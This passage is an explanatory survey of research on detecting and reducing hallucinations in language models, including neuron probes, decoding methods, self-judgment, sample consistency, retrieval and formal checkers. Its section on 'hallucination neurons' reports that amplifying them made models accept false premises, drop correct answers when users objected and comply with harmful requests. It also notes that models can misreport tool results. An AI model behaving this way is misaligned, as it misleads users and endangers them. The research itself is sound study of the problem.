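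| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 69.5% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Gao and colleagues describe the classifiers as robust in every setting, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance on questions about invented things. High scores on these questions should also be interpreted cautiously, because the right response to a question about a nonexistent medicine is to decline or question it, so a classifier can do well by distinguishing refusals from answers. The trivia questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects than those it always gets right, so the neurons may partly reflect how obscure the subject is.

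To test the neurons' effects, the researchers multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as a question about cats' feathers), follow misleading passages, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is untrue or unsafe. The trend was not steady in every model, which the researchers suggest is because strong amplification sometimes pushed activations outside their normal range. The neurons also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, so they probably formed in pretraining.

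In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, with AUROCs in Gemma-3-4B of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on general questions from the web.

But the selected neurons were largely interchangeable. Of the 22 selected in Gemma-3-4B across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not selected. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the penalty on weights tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the data can determine which. The lists of selected neurons changed considerably when the researchers resampled the training data, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions. The classifiers therefore detect a pattern spread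 over many neurons rather than a few neurons that produce hallucinations.

Switching off nine selected neurons in Gemma-3-4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues interpret this 2.4-percentage-point drop as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect. But switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons. In the medical model, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones raised it by 1.8 points, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

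Suppressing the neurons did not make the models more accurate in either case. This doesn't rule out over-compliance as the explanation, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong and so penalised a model for guessing less often. The researchers did not report refusals separately or test whether suppression damaged the models' other abilities, so the lower accuracy could reflect more caution, more errors or general damage.

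## Adding a check during or after generation

Developers can add a step to the program that runs the model that can assess a token or a statement and change what the user reads. Unlike the features and neurons in the previous section, this step is designed as a check. The errors it can catch depend on where it gets its information. If it relies only on the model's own weights, it can expose a slip or a guess, but it has no independent record to compare with a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly.

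### Signals from inside the network

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early method, changes the scores of candidate tokens before the decoding rule picks one. It builds on the observation that right answers often gain probability in the network's upper layers. In the paper's example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the upper layers.

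At each step, the program applies the output calculation to the vectors from a set of earlier layers, as the logit lens does. It picks the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer N. Each candidate then gets the score

score(w) = log(q_N(w) / q_M(w))

where q_N and q_M are the token's probabilities at the two layers. Softmax turns these scores into new probabilities. The program drops any token with less than a tenth of the leading token's final probability. Without this rule, an absurd token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would win.

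The invented model from earlier gives "Sydney" 54%, "Canberra" 33% and "Melbourne" 10%. Suppose an earlier layer gave them 50%, 5% and 10%. Dividing the final probabilities by the earlier ones gives ratios of 1.08, 6.6 and 1, so DoLa raises "Canberra" to about 76%. If the earlier layer had instead given "Sydney" 5% and "Canberra" 50%, DoLa would raise "Sydney" to about 87%. The formula favors tokens whose probability rises in later layers, whether or not they are true.

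On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised a combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Part of the gain came from answering more often. The test counts a refusal as true, and in the 33-billion-weight model, refusals fell from 38% to 8% while the share of responses scored as true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Among answers that weren't refusals, the true share rose from about 39% to about 53%. When the models had to pick the best of several answers, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 32.2% in the smallest model but barely changed in the other three.

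Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, propose a newer method, DESCAPE, which uses a signal from the feed-forward layers. They zeroed the feed-forward outputs in several neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. It fell most for layers 12 to 18 in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, and for layers 20 to 26 in a Mistral model of similar size. For a candidate token v, the signal is

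δ(v) = log p(v) − log p_off(v)

where p_off is the probability with those layers' feed-forward outputs set to zero. A high value means that the token depends heavily on these layers. The signal was high for names and numbers and close to zero for function words. Unusually high values were more common for false tokens than for others, but the two groups overlapped.

Running the network twice for every token would be slow, so the researchers trained a small probe to estimate δ from a single run. DESCAPE then scores each candidate as

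score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 · max(0, δ(v) − 3) + b(v)

where the bonus b(v) is 0.3 if δ(v) is at least 0.5 and below 3, and zero otherwise. A beam search keeps the five partial texts with the highest totals.

If δ is 5 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Canberra", "Sydney" scores −0.62 − 1 = −1.62 and "Canberra" scores −1.11 + 0.3 = −0.81, so the method picks "Canberra". If the values of δ were swapped, the method would penalise the right answer. This could easily happen, because a true fact can also depend strongly on the layers that hold it.

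The table shows the combined TruthfulQA score and FActScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer.

| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Mistral | TruthfulQA, Qwen | Biographies, Llama | Biographies, Mistral | Biographies, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
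| Beam search | 44.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| DoLa | 39.3 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 28.6 |
| Self-Refine | 46.6 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| DESCAPE | 48.5 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

DESCAPE had the best TruthfulQA score for every model, but it beat ordinary beam search by less than a point with Mistral and Qwen. With Llama, the share of true answers fell slightly, from 62.9% under greedy decoding to 62.0%, while the share of informative answers rose from 69.9% to 78.2%. The 20-point gain on biographies appeared only with Llama.

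Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that δ produces the gains. If it did, using the exact value of δ should work at least as well as using the probe's estimate, but the exact value gave lower TruthfulQA scores in all three models. In a pilot on 100 questions, two runs with identical settings scored 52.8 and 48.2, so small differences may be noise.

DoLa did worse than greedy decoding on both tests with Qwen and on TruthfulQA with Llama. Ryu and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. Still, its gains on the 2023 models evidently do not automatically carry over to newer ones.

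Both methods can only rerank candidates the model already produces. DESCAPE is meant for cases where the model contains the answer but would output something else, and its designers acknowledge that it does not detect when the model lacks the answer. If nothing in the weights favours a person's true birthday over other dates, rescoring the dates cannot identify the right one.

### Asking the same model to judge a claim

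A second pass can check a claim once it is complete. The simplest way is to put the claim into a new prompt, ask the model whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues introduced this measure, known as P(True), in 2022. A later version divides it by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the model assigns 30% to "True", 10% to "False" and the remaining 60% to other tokens, P(True) is 0.3 and the normalised version is 0.75.

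Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, turn the question round. They measure how probable the words of a claim y are after a prompt that announces a true statement, and again after a prompt that announces a false one. The difference is

E(y) = log q_1(y) − log q_0(y)

where q_1 and q_0 are the two probabilities. They divide each logarithm by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of prompts. Bayes' rule then suggests the estimate

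P(true) = σ(E(y) + log(π_1 / π_0))

where σ is the logistic function used for truth probes, and π_1 and π_0 are the shares of true and false claims among those under test. Suppose a claim averages −1.2 per token after the first prompt and −1.6 after the second. E is then 0.4, and if half of all claims are true, the estimate is about 60%.

The subtraction removes influences that have nothing to do with truth. A rare name makes a claim improbable after either prompt, so its effect largely cancels. The researchers prove a bound for the case where both log-probabilities have errors with the same mean and the same standard deviation s. If the errors have correlation ρ, and the assumed share of true claims is right, then

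calibration error ≤ s / (2√2) · √(1 − ρ)

With s = 1, the bound is 0.35 when the errors are unrelated and 0.11 when ρ is 0.9.

The measure was tested on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion weights. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of claims that were true.

| Measure | Calibration error, all languages | AUROC, all languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, Hindi |
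|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Contrast of two prompts | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The contrast separates true from false claims about as well as normalised P(True), and its estimates are closer to how often claims are actually true. But good calibration alone doesn't make a measure useful. On a test where half the claims are true, a measure that returned 50% for every claim would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell true claims from false ones. In Hindi and Thai, the contrast had a calibration error of only 0.06, largely because its estimates stayed close to 50%.

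The formula also needs the share of true claims, which a developer rarely knows in advance. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% but kept the formula's assumed share at 50%, the calibration error rose to about 0.4 at the extreme. Post-training also weakened the signal, with an AUROC of 0.74 for base models and 0.65 for instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format. Popular misconceptions can pass this test because people state them in text that they present as true.

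An ordinary user cannot see token probabilities but can ask the model whether a statement is true. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested this approach with 26,803 sentences based on known facts. They had each model paraphrase a sentence, then change one key word to make a plausible falsehood, such as turning a Scottish musician into an Irish one. In a separate prompt, they asked the model whether each version contained misinformation. They tested Llama on only a sample of the sentences.

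| Model | False sentences caught, direct answer | False sentences caught, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Reasoning helped, but it also raised the share of true sentences that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged from about 4% to 11%, as calculated from the published precision. The test contained equal numbers of true and false sentences. If only 100 of 1,000 sentences were false, the model with reasoning would, at the same rates, catch 58 of them and wrongly flag about 100 true sentences.

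With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the falsehoods about geography and companies but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on popular subjects, which would be consistent with checking an answer relying on the same stored knowledge as producing one.

This study used old models, which wrote the falsehoods on instruction. Kadotani and colleagues argue that these falsehoods resemble real hallucinations, because when they blanked out the changed word and had the model fill it in, it filled in the false word 3.17% of the time, against 0.775% by chance. But the model usually filled in some other word. When a model writes a falsehood unprompted, the false word is its highest-scoring token, so the falsehood should be harder for the same model to detect.

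### Agreement between several answers

A program can also ask the original question several times and compare the answers, instead of requesting a verdict. The three different birthdays given for Kalai showed that the model was guessing. The program has to compare meanings rather than exact wording, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer.

In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a measure called semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that the program leaves to a language model. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

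SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c) (summed over all groups c)

A simple version estimates P(c) by the share of samples in the group. Suppose five samples are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" and "Melbourne". The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 1.05

The value would be zero if all five answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if each had a different meaning. The program can withhold an answer or send it for review when the value exceeds a chosen threshold.

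Generating a long answer many times takes a lot of computation, and the versions may cover different points. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes ConFactCheck, a method that needs less computation and tests the individual facts in one answer. It marks names, numbers and other key facts in each sentence. A small model writes a question for each fact, and the main model or a different one answers it at a low temperature. GPT-4.1 mini then checks whether the new answer agrees with the original.

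In one example, the text gives Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When the program asks for the years separately, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch exposes the false date. The program also checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens when the model answers. If these are too similar, it flags the fact even if the two answers match.

The researchers compared the method with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that checks a text against several other samples. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

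| Test set | ConFactCheck, Llama | SelfCheckGPT, Llama | ConFactCheck, Qwen | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WebQA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Neither method is consistently better, so ConFactCheck's main advantage is that it needs fewer calls to the model. The scores also look better than they are, because random guessing on this scale gets a score equal to the share of items that are false, not 0.5. When a set has many wrong answers, that baseline is high for every method.

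Every method of this kind assumes that a model gives consistent answers when it has learned a fact and varied answers when it has not. The assumption fails for a falsehood that the model has learned well. If a model samples "Sydney" 95% of the time, all five answers will be "Sydney" in about 77% of trials, giving a semantic entropy of zero. ConFactCheck would also miss the error. It would turn the sentence into "What is the capital of Australia?", receive "Sydney" again and record a match. In its second test, one token would be far more probable than the rest, which the method treats as a sign of knowledge.

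The probabilities that make the model write the falsehood once also make it repeat the falsehood, so asking again adds no new evidence. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that comparing samples worked less well on associated hallucinations. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on similar text are likely to share popular misconceptions. A true answer can also fail the test if the model gives it only slightly more probability than a rival answer.

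### Reasoning before the answer

A model can also do some checking within a single reply. GPT-4, as described earlier, wrote that 9,677 equals 13 × 745. If a model then writes out the multiplication and gets 9,685, that number becomes part of the input for the next run. Attention heads can then bring the two numbers together, and a token such as "No" or "Wait" may get the highest score. The model then continues with a corrected claim. The decoding rule still picks every token by its score, and no separate program has ruled the factorisation false, but the written result gives later runs information that no single run could have computed in time.

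This works well for multiplication because the model can calculate the right result from a rule, but it has no such rule for a birthday. It can write a date and then a sentence doubting the date, but both come from the same weights. Reasoning can still help a model recall a fact it has learned, since each related detail it writes gives the later layers another cue. In Kadotani and colleagues' example, the model wrote that the musician was Scottish, not Irish, before giving its verdict.

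*ListQA*, a benchmark by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), gives an idea of how much reasoning adds. It contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award between 2010 and 2024. A model can lose points by leaving out right items or by adding wrong ones, so the benchmark uses F1, which combines precision and recall:

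F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model listed. If the correct list has four items and a model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%. A language model judges whether each item matches.

The table shows the three models that the researchers tested from memory, with reasoning switched on, and with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt.

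| Model | From memory | With reasoning | With the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |

Across the eight models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning added 2.7 to 9.2 points. The gain was larger on simple lists than on lists that also required details about each item. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that reasoning helps models organise stored knowledge but cannot replace missing knowledge. Claude's reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens, so a higher limit might have helped it more.

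Telling a model to review its answer can also make the answer worse. In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, this improved the biographies written by all three models. But on TriviaQA, the word overlap with the reference answer fell from 54.4 to 46.8 for Mistral and from 56.0 to 47.3 for Qwen, and barely changed for Llama. Longer answers score lower on this measure, so added length may explain part of the drop. The method also took about seven times as long per token as greedy decoding.

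One of Llama's revised answers shows that a correction can be incomplete. The question was which Northern European country had the best scores since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school pupils, and the reference answer was Estonia. The revised answer first described Finland as consistently among the top countries, then listed Finland as the leader in 2015 and Estonia as the leader from 2018.

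False alarms can make self-correction harmful overall. At the rates calculated above for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that gets 900 of 1,000 claims right would flag 58 wrong claims and about 100 right ones. If rewriting repaired half of the flagged wrong claims and spoiled half of the flagged right ones, the model would gain 29 right claims and lose about 50, so its accuracy would fall by about two percentage points. The same procedure could help a less accurate model, which would have more errors to repair and fewer right claims to spoil.

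### Documents, tools and formal checkers

Outside information can correct a falsehood that the model would otherwise repeat every time. The usual method is retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. The model then processes them like any other text.

The last column of the *ListQA* table shows how much this can help when the search is perfect. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page an annotator had used to write each question, and the models' scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Gemma 4 31B scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini from memory but higher when both had the page. The models could evidently assemble such lists but lacked the facts, or at least access to them.

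Even the best scores from memory were low for models current in spring 2026. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 led with an F1 of 36.5. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7, the highest score of any model without the page. An omission lowers F1 even if everything the model wrote is true, so these scores are not error rates. The share of listed items and details whose wording appears in the reference answer is a looser measure, but it comes closer to an error rate. That share was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning. The rest includes true items in different words as well as false ones.

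The questions are also harder than most that users ask. They focus on 2017 to 2024 and often need several conditions at once, and the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer. Every model examined did better on questions about permanent facts than on those limited to certain years. About 78% of the questions concern North America, and scores were lowest for Africa and Asia, so the overall figures may overstate how well the models perform for users outside North America.

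Even with the right page in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 fell about 15 points short of a perfect score, and the smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, reached only 37.6. Some of the shortfall comes from formatting and from pages too long for the smaller models, but a model can also skip a row of a table or read the wrong column. A live search can also find the wrong page, or a page that contains errors. If the page gave Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that follows its sources would repeat the error. *PHRBench*, described earlier, found that false background in a prompt lowered accuracy in this way.

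Documents can also be used to check an answer after the model has written it. FActScore splits a biography into short claims and looks for support for each one in a reference source. A program could do this before the user saw the text and remove unsupported claims, which would compare the answer with a source outside the model. It would still miss errors in the source, and it might delete true claims that the source doesn't mention.

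*Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) proposes making the comparison before each token is chosen. A checker with access to a knowledge base marks every possible next token as safe or unsafe, given the text so far. The program then takes the most probable safe token, and stops if there is none. If the checker rejects "Sydney" and "Melbourne" after "The capital of Australia is", the invented model writes "Canberra", although it gives "Sydney" a higher probability.

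A second version adds up the probabilities of the safe tokens. In the example, "Canberra" and "a" together have 37%. If the developer has set a minimum of 50%, the program retrieves more documents, updates the checker and tries again. If that doesn't help, it declines to answer. The low total is a useful warning that the model's predictions conflict with the knowledge base.

Alpay and Alakkad prove that if the checker never approves a token that conflicts with the knowledge base, the finished text will not conflict with it either. They also prove that if the checker wrongly rejects a true continuation, the program can never write it. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. The hard part is building such a checker, because it would have to judge unfinished sentences, and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might continue with "according to a common mistake". The proof also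 guarantees only consistency with the knowledge base, so a base that listed Sydney as the capital would force the model to write a falsehood.

The paper's rise in accuracy from 72% to 89% is illustrative, not measured. Its estimate of how long checking would take is also hypothetical, but it shows the scale of the problem. Checking 50,000 tokens at each of 128 steps, at 40 microseconds per check, would take 256 seconds. The researchers calculate that ruling out most tokens in advance and checking the rest in batches could cut this to about 8 seconds.

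Tools that compute an answer avoid some of these problems. If a model writes code to multiply 13 by 745 and a computer runs it, the result is 9,685, regardless of what the model would have predicted. But if the code solves the wrong problem, the answer will be wrong. The model can also misreport the result, which it receives as text.

A proof checker is stricter, accepting a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a model cannot get a faulty step past it by writing persuasively. But the checker does not test whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant. Alpay and Alakkad unintentionally give an example. They include a proof of their consistency theorem for the proof checker Lean, and apply the theorem to a toy language with three tokens, "fact", "support" and "filler". Their knowledge base permits any text without "filler".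 The program outputs "fact, fact, fact", which satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the world.
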